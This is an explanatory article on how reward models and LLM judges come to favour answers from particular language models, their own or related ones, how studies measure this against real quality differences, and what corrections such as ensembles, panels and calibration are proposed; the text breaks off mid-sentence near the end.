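# Reward model ensembles, score calibration and debiasing data as corrections for graders that favour particular language models

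## How reward models and LLM judges grade answers

Most requests to a large language model (LLM) have no answer key, so grading the answers takes judgement. Human raters are slow and cost money, and developers now give most of the work to other models. A *grader* is any model that scores or compares answers, and the *generator* is the language model that wrote the answer. Some graders are *reward models*, which learn from recorded preferences to give each answer a single number. Others are *LLM judges*, which are language models prompted or fine-tuned to state a verdict. Both can rate one generator's answers higher than their quality justifies. Because grades are used to rank models publicly and to train new ones, researchers have proposed a range of corrections.

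### Reward models

Reward models are trained on preference pairs. An annotator, human or machine, reads a prompt *x* with two answers and marks one as chosen and the other as rejected. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the standard method. The developer takes an existing language model, the *base model*, and adds a small linear layer that converts the model's internal state at the end of the answer into one number, the score *r*.

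That number acquires a meaning through the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests. Each contestant has a hidden strength, and the chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two strengths:

$$P(\text{chosen beats rejected}) = \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores imply an even chance. A lead of one point implies 73%, and a lead of two points 88%. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the Bradley-Terry loss, averaged over all pairs:

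$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

If the chosen answer already leads by two points, the loss is 0.13 and training changes little. If it trails by two points, the loss is 2.13, and the push to reverse the order is about seven times as strong.

The loss depends only on the difference between two answers' scores. As Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score leaves every predicted preference unchanged, so a score of 7 means nothing by itself. But adding a constant to only one generator's scores changes the prediction whenever its answer is compared with another generator's. The loss also has no term for why the annotator chose an answer. If the chosen answers in the data tend to share some habit of wording, a reward model can lower its loss by rewarding that habit.

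### LLM judges

An LLM can judge answers with only a prompt, though some developers fine-tune a model for the job. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) named the practice and developed much of its method in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. In their *pairwise* format, the judge receives a question with two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. Their prompt told the model to act as an impartial judge, to explain its comparison before giving the verdict, and to ignore the order and length of the answers.

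In the *single-score* format, the judge rates one answer in isolation. With a sample prompt from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the judge writes a step-by-step analysis and then gives a whole number from 1 to 10, covering helpfulness, accuracy and clarity together. Grading twenty generators this way takes 20 judgements per question, whereas comparing every pair takes 190. According to Zheng and colleagues, however, single scores can miss small differences between two answers and may shift when the judge model changes.

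Either format can include a reference solution. In an early test on maths questions, GPT-4 marked wrong answers as correct in 14 of 20 trials without a reference and in 3 of 20 with one.

The *rubric* format has spread more recently. The judge checks an answer against a list of criteria and returns a yes or no on each, and the answer's score is the share of criteria it meets, sometimes weighted. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, compared this format with the older two. A short program could check some criteria, such as "no commas". Others require judgement, such as those about tone in HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations with 48,562 criteria. Some HealthBench criteria are negative, so meeting them lowers the score. A rubric removes the problems of answer order and an arbitrary number scale, but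 the judge still has to decide whether each criterion holds.

### Elo ratings

Pairwise verdicts yield win rates, and a rating system turns win rates into a single scale. The usual one is Elo, borrowed from chess. If generator A has rating *R*<sub>A</sub> and generator B has rating *R*<sub>B</sub>, A's expected win rate is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

with a tie counting as half a win. Take a generator rated 1200 against one rated 1270. The exponent is 70/400, or 0.175, and 10 to that power is about 1.50. The expected win rate is therefore 1/2.50, or 40%. A deficit of 400 points would bring it down to 9%.

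The Elo rating system is the Bradley-Terry model in different units. An Elo gap of 400 points corresponds to a gap of about 2.3 on a reward model's scale, and a gap of 70 points to about 0.4. A researcher can therefore check whether a reward model's scores imply the same win rates as ratings based on human votes, such as those on the website Chatbot Arena.

### Where developers use graders

Leaderboards are the most visible use of LLM judges. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis runs one called GDPval-AA, in which models produce documents and other files for 220 professional tasks. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company draws one of three LLM judges (GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Claude Opus 5) for each comparison and shows it two submissions labelled only A and B. It then fits Bradley-Terry ratings to the verdicts. Claude Opus 5 is also one of the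 ranked models. In late November 2026, the top three entries on Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* had ratings of 1866, 1857 and 1856, each with a margin of error of about 26 points. A ten-point lead implies a win rate of 51.4%, so a bias of two percentage points in the judging could reverse the order.

Graders also label preference data. A developer samples two answers to each prompt, has a grader pick the winner, and trains the next model on the resulting pairs. In one experiment in *CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a reward model chose between the answers of two generators, and the researchers trained a third model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the choices.

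In reinforcement learning, the model under training writes an answer, the grader scores it, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Unfair grades therefore affect the trained model itself, as well as misleading readers when they are used for a leaderboard. The grader has long been a reward model, but it can also be an LLM judge. In one baseline of *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), OpenAI's o3-mini graded each answer on a rating scale and a linear formula converted the grade into a reward.

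### Generator preference and its kinds

*Generator preference* is the credit a grader gives one generator's answers beyond what their quality earns. Zhu and colleagues, who call it "model preference bias", report the case of Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a small Google model that researchers had tuned further with SimPO, a method for training directly on preference pairs. Votes on Chatbot Arena gave this model a rating of 1216 and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini a rating of 1272, which implies that the Gemma model should win about 42% of their contests. Scores from Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a widely used reward model, implied a win rate of roughly 79%. The comparison is rough because the votes and the scores come from different sets of prompts, but that seems unlikely to explain a gap of 37 percentage points.

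Something similar happens on AlpacaEval, a leaderboard where an LLM judge compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline. The same small model has a win rate of 72.4%, while GPT-4o, which Arena voters placed 69 points above it, has 57.5%.

Generator preference is called *self-preference* when the grader and the generator are the same model. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a judge's tendency to score its own outputs above equally good outputs from other models. In the paper's example, two answers have the same true quality of 0.5, but the judge gives its own answer 0.65 and the other 0.40. The definition requires equal quality because a strong model that ranks itself first may be right.

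*Family preference* is a grader's favour towards other models in its own family, such as Gemma 3 27B favouring answers from Gemma 3 12B. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) separated it from self-preference by having no judge score its own answers. A reward model writes no answers, so strictly speaking it cannot show self-preference, but it can favour models from the same family as its base model.

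The Skywork case fits neither description, because the reward model descends from Meta's Llama and the generator it overrated descends from Google's Gemma. Zhu and colleagues scored answers from all 228 generators on AlpacaEval and found many models of about 7 billion parameters near the top, far higher than their size would suggest. These models had typically undergone preference optimisation. They concluded that reward models favour a *class of similarly trained models* rather than particular ones. This is plausible but not fully supported, since many of those generators have no Arena rating to check against. The categories also overlap. Pombal and colleagues count models trained on a judge's own data among those it may favour, and note that most current models are probably related to some degree through shared training data.

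### Position, length and format biases

Graders also favour answers for reasons unrelated to who wrote them. *Position bias* is a preference for the answer in a particular slot, usually the first. *Length bias*, also called verbosity bias, is a preference for longer answers even when the extra words add nothing. *Format bias* is a preference for headings, bold type and bullet points over the same content in plain prose.

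Zheng and colleagues measured position bias by swapping the order of two similar answers. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in 24%. They proposed a correction that is now common: judge each pair twice, once in each order, and record a tie if the verdicts differ.

Recent studies disagree about how much the order of two answers affects an LLM judge's verdict. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five newer judges and called this position bias negligible, at no more than 0.04 on a scale where 1 means that the judge always picks the favoured side. Awuni and colleagues tested four older open-weight model families and found that 55.4% of verdicts named a different winner after the answers swapped places. Differences between the models surely explain part of the gap. But Soumik used pairs of identical answers, and judges tested in 2023 that reliably called identical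 answers a tie still leaned towards the first of two similar ones, so the low figure is weak evidence about bias between real answers that are close in quality.

To test for length and format bias, Soumik used pairs of answers with equivalent content, so that a fair judge would declare a tie. Positive numbers in the table mean that the judge favoured the longer answer or the formatted one.

| Judge | Length bias | Format bias |
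|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

Four of the five judges chose the formatted version in 73% to 97% of cases, while two human annotators who looked at 30 of the pairs chose it 57% of the time. The human sample is small, but the difference is large, so even if formatted answers are easier to read, that may not fully explain the judges' preference.

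Position bias helps whichever answer is in the favoured position, so randomising the order stops it from favouring one generator over many comparisons. Length and format biases remain, because a generator that habitually writes long, heavily formatted answers benefits in every comparison, and the result looks just like favouritism towards that model. The effect can be large. In the o3-mini baseline in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, training on the judge's scores raised the AlpacaEval win rate of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct from 30.0% to 42.2%, but the win rate adjusted for answer length fell from 28.2% to 26.9%. Such an adjustment removes generator preference that comes from length, but it would not correct a judge that favours answers from related models at equal length and in the same layout.

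### Kinds of correction

A *score offset* adds a constant to a grader's scores for one generator's answers. *Calibration* adjusts a grader's scores or probabilities so that they match human preferences or known outcomes. An *ensemble* combines the scores of several reward models into one. A *panel* pools the verdicts of several LLM judges, preferably from different families. A *debiasing dataset* contains preference pairs in which the answer with the over-rewarded trait is the worse one, and developers retrain the grader on these pairs. Researchers can also edit a grader directly by changing its weights or altering its activations as it runs.

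## Where a grader's preference for a generator comes from

A grader's preference for a generator can have more than one cause, and the right correction depends on the cause. The grader can inherit the preference from the language model it was built on or learn it from training data. It may also give higher scores to text that it can easily predict. These causes overlap, and researchers disagree about how much each one matters.

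### The base model

A reward model starts out as a language model, so it may keep some of that model's preferences. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RewardBench 2* while building a benchmark for reward models. They collected answers from eight generators to 977 chat prompts and scored them with reward models built on three kinds of base model: Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, and Tulu, which the Allen Institute for AI makes by training Llama further.

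Reward models use different scales, so the researchers converted each one's scores into a ranking of the eight answers to each prompt and averaged the ranks. They then compared how different reward models ranked the same generator, which avoids having to know how good its answers are. Suppose Qwen-based reward models rank Qwen's answers 2.5 on average, while Llama-based ones rank them 3. The quality of the answers should affect both rankings in the same way, so the half-place gap must come from the graders.

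Each group of reward models ranked answers from its own base model, or from that model's close relatives, higher than the other groups did. The difference was small but statistically significant, and it remained when the researchers separated the reward models by training data.

The method measures only relative preference, so it can't show whether Qwen-based reward models overrate Qwen or the others underrate it. It also assumes that the graders are equally able to judge answers. On the benchmark's maths questions, a Qwen-based reward model scored 71.6% and a Llama-based one of similar size, trained on the same data, scored 61.7%. If Qwen's answers contained better maths, the Qwen-based grader might rank them higher because it judges maths more accurately. This is less of a worry because the 977 prompts were general chat.

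Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were both trained from the same pretrained model, but reward models built on Tulu ranked Tulu's answers higher than reward models built on Llama did. At least some of the preference must therefore come from the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant.

Developers also have a reason to keep grader and generator in the same family. Malik and colleagues trained a Tulu model by reinforcement learning with 17 different reward models. One built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 72.9 on their benchmark but raised the Tulu model's average on nine tasks only from 54.1 to 54.5. One built on Tulu, with the same preference data, scored only 67.9 on the benchmark but raised the average to 60.4. Matching families makes sense for training, where the reward model compares a generator's answers with each other and any constant bonus for that generator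 cancels out. The bonus would not cancel out when comparing Tulu with other models, so the same reward model would be a poor choice for that.

### From word probabilities to reward scores

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, looked for the source of such differences inside the base model. They took ten leading reward models, some built on Llama and some on Gemma, and asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Then they scored every token in the model's vocabulary as a possible answer. (A token is a word or a piece of a word.)

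Llama-based reward models gave relatively high ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", while Gemma-based ones favoured words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing ever, so it can't just reflect a tendency to score certain words highly whatever the question. In one pair of reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama-based model to variants of "Freedom".

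The same split appeared in the language models themselves, in the probabilities that Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B assigned to the same words. It was present in both the instruction-tuned versions and the earlier pretrained versions.

They also expressed the difference between two language models as a reward. In the standard theory of reinforcement learning from human feedback, training a base model on a reward *r* while penalising large changes produces a new model with probabilities

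$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where *x* is the prompt, *y* is the answer and *β* sets the strength of the reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$\beta\, r(x,y) = \log \pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x) + \text{a constant for each prompt}$$

For any two models, the difference in their log-probabilities is the reward that would turn the first into the second, whether or not one was trained from the other.

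The raw difference is a poor guide in practice because it can be huge for tokens that neither model would ever produce. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied it by the token's average probability under the two models. With *p* for Gemma's probability and *q* for Llama's, the score is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

A token whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million has a log difference of 6.9 but a score of about 0.000003, while one that rises from 10% to 50% has a log difference of 1.6 and a score of 0.48. On the question about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" had the highest score, at 0.50. "Love" scored −0.39, and only a formatting mark scored lower. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models of different sizes, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

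The researchers also trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. The gap between the two was widest at the start and narrowed early on. With about 77,000 preference pairs, it levelled off a third of the way through training and never closed. It took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to bring the two models close together, and even then reward models built on Qwen stayed apart from both. A large gap also remained between two reward models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 pairs, although that team used a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text.

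These experiments scored single words rather than answers from competing generators, so they are only indirect evidence about generator preference. The mechanism is still plausible, because models in one family tend to assign high probability to each other's text, and a reward model that keeps traces of its base model's probabilities would give that text an advantage.

### Training data

Preference data can add its own bias. Malik and colleagues trained some reward models on the Tulu preference data, about 270,000 pairs in which GPT-4o picked the winner, and others on about 80,000 pairs collected by the company Skywork. The first group ranked Tulu's answers higher than the second did. This makes sense because the Tulu data included answers from an early Tulu model, and Tulu's developers used the data to train a later one. A stylistic habit that often won in those pairs would earn a higher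 reward and also become more common in Tulu's answers. A similar effect may explain why reward models overrate small models trained with preference optimisation.

LLM judges have a related problem. Developers often use a strong model (the *teacher*) to write training answers for a smaller one (the *student*), then use the same strong model, or a related one, to judge the student. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when the teacher is related to the judge.

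In one experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Separate copies of two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, were then fine-tuned on each set of answers. These copies started from the pretrained versions, because the instruction-tuned versions might already have learned from other models' output. Each of the three teacher models then judged its own student's answers against those of another teacher's student on two benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

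The *preference leakage score* compares a student's win rate under its own teacher, *W*<sub>own</sub>, with its win rate under the other teacher, *W*<sub>other</sub>:

$$\frac{W_{\text{own}} - \bar{W}}{\bar{W}}, \qquad \bar{W} = \frac{W_{\text{own}} + W_{\text{other}}}{2}$$

The final score is the average of this quantity for the two students. If each student wins 60% of contests under its own teacher and 40% under the other, the score is 20%.

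The score was 23.6% for the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini. If the students were evenly matched, each would win 62% of the contests judged by its own teacher and 38% of those judged by the other. The score for the larger Qwen students was 27.9%. For GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, it was close to zero with both student models. A score near zero means the two judges agreed about the students, but it doesn't prove that they were fair, since both may have favoured the same one.

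Li and colleagues distinguish three relationships between judge and teacher: they are the same model, one descends from the other, or they belong to the same family. Descent can run in either direction, so a judge trained on another model's output may also favour that model. To test descent, the researchers fine-tuned Mistral on the judge's answers, then used it to write the training answers for a new student.

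| Relationship between judge and teacher | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher learned from the judge, same prompts used again | 19.3% |
| Teacher learned from the judge, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family and series (such as GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o) | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series (such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o) | 2.8% |

The effect was almost as large when there was a second model between the judge and the student, so a developer could use training data from an apparently unrelated model and still benefit. Belonging to the same model family had a much smaller effect on its own. The 2.8% for different series may be too low, because GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro are weaker judges and more random verdicts would push the score towards zero.

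The score depended heavily on how the student learned from the teacher. Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers gave the score of 23.6%. The score was 5.2% when the student learned from the teacher's choices between existing answers, and −2.7% when it only saw four of the teacher's answers as examples in its prompt. The teacher's wording and layout therefore seem to contribute more to the bias than its preferences do. The score also rose steadily with the share of training data that came from the teacher, with no safe threshold.

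A judge can favour its student without recognising it. When asked whether an answer came from their own student, the three judges were right 41% to 53% of the time, about the same as guessing. The answers did contain detectable signs of the teacher, since a small classifier trained for the task could tell the three teachers' students apart with 82.4% accuracy.

To find out what that signature was, Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers without changing their meaning. For students of GPT and Gemini, removing stylistic features cut the score from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing formatting cut it to 9.8%. For students of Llama and Gemini, the same edits only reduced it from 18.8% to about 14.5%. Style and formatting seem to account for half of the effect in the first case and a quarter in the second. These shares are rough because having one model rewrite every answer also makes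 the answers more alike.

*Beyond the Surface* (2025), a study of how to measure self-preference, also found that a judge's post-training data and the style of the answers affect how much it favours its own answers.

### Familiar text

A simpler explanation is that judges favour text they find easy to predict. Researchers measure this with *perplexity*. For an answer of *n* tokens, where the judge assigns probability *p<sub>i</sub>* to token *i* given everything before it,

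$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i\right)$$

A perplexity of 4 means the judge was, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among four equally likely ones. A model's own answers usually have low perplexity when it scores them because it wrote them by choosing likely tokens.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used votes from Chatbot Arena to measure how often each judge agreed with human voters. GPT-4 agreed 94.5% of the time when voters preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other answer. This gap of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight judges tested. It may overstate the bias, because voters preferred GPT-4 in 88% of these contests, so an uncertain judge could match most votes by choosing the usual winner.

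The researchers then calculated the difference in perplexity between the two answers in each pair, grouped pairs with similar differences, and compared the judge's choices with the voters'. In four of six open models, all except dolly-v2-12b and stablelm-tuned-alpha-7b, low perplexity raised an answer's chance of winning more than it did with human voters. For those four, the judge's own answers and other models' answers won about equally often at the same perplexity. Wataoka and colleagues concluded that judges favour their own answers because the text is familiar to them.

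That conclusion is a little too strong. Perplexities weren't available for GPT-4, the model with the strongest bias. One of the four models that favoured low-perplexity answers, oasst-pythia-12b, slightly underrated its own answers compared with human voters, even though it could predict them more easily. Familiarity may bias a judge towards its own answers, but other influences can evidently outweigh it.

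Later studies mostly suggest that judges prefer answers from their own model family partly because those answers have lower perplexity under the judge. Awuni and colleagues found that judges assigned about twice as much probability per token to answers from their own family as to other answers (a perplexity of about 2 rather than 4). Controlling for this reduced their estimate of family preference by 61%, though they present the figure as descriptive rather than causal.

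*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) studied judges comparing answers in different languages and found correlations of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between a judge's preference and the difference in perplexity. Squaring those figures suggests perplexity accounts for about 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. When the difference in perplexity was the same, the judge was also more likely to choose an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one.

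Another possible cause is that judges recognise their own writing. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference is related to a judge's ability to identify its own output. Self-preference was also more severe when judges compared two answers directly than when they checked a single answer against a rubric, perhaps because a rival answer makes their own easier to spot. But recognition can't explain every case, since the judges Li and colleagues studied favoured students they couldn't identify.

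The strongest challenge to the familiarity explanation comes from *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which removed the models' own writing from the test. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. The same models then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7. Each model had recognisable habits, and a simple classifier could identify which one had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

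Seven of the ten models rated their own selections higher on average. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but most other judges also rated its selections highly. Self-preference was only 0.003 points, effectively zero, after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and each judge's strictness and left out two judges that gave almost everything similar scores.

Chae and colleagues take this as evidence against the familiarity explanation, since a model's own choices should be the most familiar to it. But they held the wording constant, and wording largely determines perplexity. Their result suggests that a judge doesn't favour a selection just because it would have made the same one, but leaves open whether judges favour sentences they would have written.

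The same study found that a label could create self-preference where there had been none. Judges gave a selection 0.43 points more when the prompt called it "your own selection" than when it credited another language model, whether or not the label was true. The effect matters when a model knowingly grades its own drafts, but it can't explain favouritism on leaderboards that hide the generators' names.

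### Does training erase the base model's influence?

*Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (Kumar, He and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict the idea that reward models inherit lasting preferences from their base models. Kumar, He and colleagues added short statements such as "I am a woman." to the start of answers and measured how this changed a reward model's preferences. They trained reward models from seven base models on several datasets, including four drawn from Reddit forums, where upvotes showed which answers people preferred.

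These statements often had a very large effect. In 98.8% of cases, a reward model built on Llama 2 7B and trained on a legal advice forum scored an answer higher with "I am a woman." added at the start than without it.

Before training, the base models had different preferences. When Kumar and colleagues asked them which answer was better, Flan-T5-Large favoured "I am white." over "I am hispanic.", while Falcon-7B did the opposite. After training on the Reddit data, the reward models showed similar patterns whatever their base model, and consistently favoured "I am a woman." and "I am black." On a dataset of machine-written answers from the AI company Anthropic, they instead tended to favour answers with no statement about gender. The researchers concluded that the bias came mainly from the preference data.

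Christian and colleagues may have found the opposite because their data contained less evidence about the trait in question. The amount of data doesn't explain the difference, since the reward models converged on Reddit datasets of only around 10,000 pairs each, while the gap between Llama and Gemma survived 77,000 pairs. If answers with a certain trait keep winning, every reward model learns to reward that trait, whatever its starting point. But training on data with little evidence about a trait does little to change what the base model already favoured. Reddit votes may well reward answers with a personal voice, whereas ordinary preference pairs seldom show whether freedom is better than love.

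Differences in method probably matter too. Kumar and colleagues mainly compared which statement the trained models favoured, but the strength of the bias still varied. On a scale from 0 to 0.5, the average effect of the gender statements on the legal advice data was 0.36 for Falcon-7B and 0.48 for Flan-T5-Large. Christian and colleagues trained with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones, so it may preserve more of the base model.

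Unlike those two studies, Malik and colleagues measured preference between generators, and they found that the base model still mattered among reward models trained on the same data. This is the most relevant evidence, and it suggests that ordinary preference data don't fully remove the bias. If the explanation above is right, adding more of the same data would help only slowly. Pairs in which a better answer from another model family beats one from the base model's own family should work faster, because training on them directly penalises the preference.

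## Separating a grader's preference from real differences in quality

A judge may rank its own answers first because they are better. If GPT-5 writes better code than a model a hundredth of its size, a fair judge should prefer GPT-5's code, even when the judge is GPT-5. Bias can also go unnoticed, because a weak model can overrate its own answers and still rank them below better ones.

Raw score comparisons are an unreliable measure of bias. In the story-element experiment by Chae and colleagues, GPT-5.5 rated its own selections 0.86 points higher than other models' selections, while Grok 4.3 rated its own 0.67 points lower. Once the researchers adjusted for quality and grader strictness, self-preference was close to zero overall.

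To get round this, researchers compare several graders on the same answers, use tasks with checkable results, or treat outside judges as the standard.

### Comparing graders on the same answers

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical questions, uses a simple version of this method. Several models rank the same set of answers. The *Answer Rank Bias* is the average rank that outside judges give an answer, minus the rank given by the model that wrote it. If outside judges rank an answer third on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, the bias is +1. Both ranks are for the same answer, so its quality cancels out.

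Pairwise comparisons need more care, because any credit a judge gives one answer comes at the expense of the other. Awuni and colleagues developed a way to handle this using four families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each family answered 194 prompts, which gave six pairs of answers per prompt. A judge from each family compared every pair in both orders, making 194 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 9,312 judgements.

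An answer scored 1 if it won in both orders, 0 if it lost in both, and 0.5 if the two verdicts named different winners. Let *P*(*j*, *c*) be the average score that judge family *j* gave candidate family *c*. Each contest shares out one point, so every judge's average across the four families is 0.5, and each cell can be written as

$$P(j,c) = 0.5 + b_c + \gamma_{jc}$$

Here *b<sub>c</sub>* is the strength of family *c*'s answers according to the whole panel, and *γ<sub>jc</sub>* is the extra support that judge *j* gives family *c*. The strengths sum to zero across families, and the extra support sums to zero across families for each judge and across judges for each family.

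The obvious way to measure family preference is to compare a judge's support for its own family *f* with its average support for the other three. In a table with one row per judge, this comparison runs along a row:

$$P(f,f) - \tfrac{1}{3}\sum_{c \neq f} P(f,c) = \tfrac{4}{3}\,(b_f + \gamma_{ff})$$

The strengths of the other three families sum to −*b<sub>f</sub>*, so subtracting their average adds another third of *b<sub>f</sub>* instead of removing it, which makes a fair judge from a strong family look biased.

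The alternative is to stay in one column, keeping the candidate family fixed and changing the judge:

$$P(f,f) - \tfrac{1}{3}\sum_{j \neq f} P(j,f) = \tfrac{4}{3}\,\gamma_{ff}$$

Every term now contains the same *b<sub>f</sub>*, which cancels.

The choice of method changed the results considerably. Qwen's judge gave Qwen's answers 0.620 and the other families' answers 0.460 on average, a row-wise score of 0.160. But the other judges also scored Qwen's answers highly, at 0.544, so the column-wise score was only 0.076. Yi's judge gave Yi's answers 0.497 and the others 0.501, a row-wise score of −0.004, which looks fair. But the other judges gave Yi's answers only 0.421, so its column-wise score was also 0.076.

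| Family | Score from its own judge | Average score from other judges | Column-wise difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.084 |
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.076 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.076 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.034 |

On average, model families gained 6.7 percentage points when the judge came from the same family (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.4). The median gap between neighbouring models in AlpacaEval's top ten in May 2026 was 1.09 points. The two figures measure different things, but a bias of this size could easily change the order of closely ranked models.

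The true effect may be larger, because the many pairs whose verdict changed with the order of the answers counted as 0.5 for both sides, which hides any favouritism. Among pairs with consistent verdicts, the gain was 21.1 points, but these pairs came disproportionately from some judges, especially Qwen's, so that figure isn't a corrected estimate.

The researchers also checked the result against human opinion. Two annotators, who didn't know which model had written which answer, agreed on 266 of 400 pairs, and 248 of these could be matched to verdicts from all four judges. In a logistic regression on the matched pairs, the coefficient for sharing a family with the judge was 0.370, which multiplies an answer's odds of winning by about 1.45. Adding the human verdicts as a control changed the coefficient to 0.382. It should have fallen if models from the judge's own family had written better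 answers. The annotators disagreed on a third of all pairs, so small differences in quality could have gone unnoticed.

The column-wise method controls for the quality of the answers but not for differences in the judges' skill. A judge that chose at random would give every family 0.5, which would count as a gain for a weak family. Yi was the weakest family and its own judge gave it 0.497, so part of its result could be noise. Noise can't explain the result for Gemma, whose judge scored its answers above 0.5 while the other judges scored them below. The average gain was positive in all 72 variations of the analysis but ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points. Removing Qwen's judge reduced it from 6.7 to 3.7 points.

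In a similar regression, controlling for perplexity reduced the coefficient by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. This reduction isn't a causal estimate, because adding a second predictor to a logistic regression can change a coefficient even when the two predictors are unrelated. A common cause, such as shared training data, could also make an answer both easier to predict and more appealing to the judge. The perplexity measure covered only the first 400 characters of each answer. A better test would vary how predictable the text is while keeping its quality constant.

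When one judge on a panel shared a family with one of the candidates, 18.5% of pairwise outcomes differed from those of a panel balanced across the four families. Favouritism probably accounts for only part of this difference. A panel made up only of Gemma judges differed from the balanced panel on 58.3% of comparisons, and the Gemma judges' main problem was a strong tendency to pick whichever answer came first.

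This method can't detect a bias that all the judges share. Zhu and colleagues' reward models seemed to generally overrate small models trained with preference optimisation. If every judge on a panel did the same, the scores within each column would match and the measured preference would be zero. Detecting a shared bias requires a standard that doesn't come from the judges.

### Tasks with checkable answers

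Answers in mathematics and programming can be checked for correctness without relying on a grader's preference. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models judge their own answers against those of seven other models on maths problems, factual questions and coding tasks. They focused on pairs with exactly one correct answer, so the right choice was clear.

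Strong models were usually right when they chose their own answers. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer to a maths problem, it was right 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Both figures are possible because the model was seldom wrong. Suppose its answer is the correct one in 96 of 100 pairs. If it chooses its own answer in all 96 and in 86% of the other four, nearly 97% of its choices in its own favour are correct.

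Even the 86% figure doesn't prove self-preference. A model that gets a problem wrong may not know what a correct solution looks like, so it might accept the same mistake from any model. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov et al., 2026) tests this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If a judge votes for its own wrong answers 60% of the time and for other models' wrong answers 50% of the time, only the 10-point difference counts as self-preference.

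When applied to four earlier experiments with 37,448 comparisons in total, this control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods had measured, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. On factual questions, for example, Llama 3.1 8B favoured its own wrong answers 35.5% of the time, but a difference of only 0.3 points remained after the control.

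The average understates the problem for some judges because several of the differences were negative and offset the positive ones. On the same factual questions, Qwen2.5-72B still favoured its own wrong answers by 19.3 points and Llama 3.3 70B by 23.3. The control also weakened Chen and colleagues' finding that judges showed less harmful self-preference if they reasoned at length before giving a verdict. Roytburg and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning had inconsistent effects and seemed to make Qwen models more biased.

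Pombal and colleagues extended the approach to rubrics. They began with the *overestimation rate*: of all the criteria that a generator's answers fail, the share that the judge marks as met. A high rate for a judge's own answers might only mean that it is lenient with everyone. The *harmful self-preference ratio* therefore compares the judge's rate for itself with its average rate for generators from other families:

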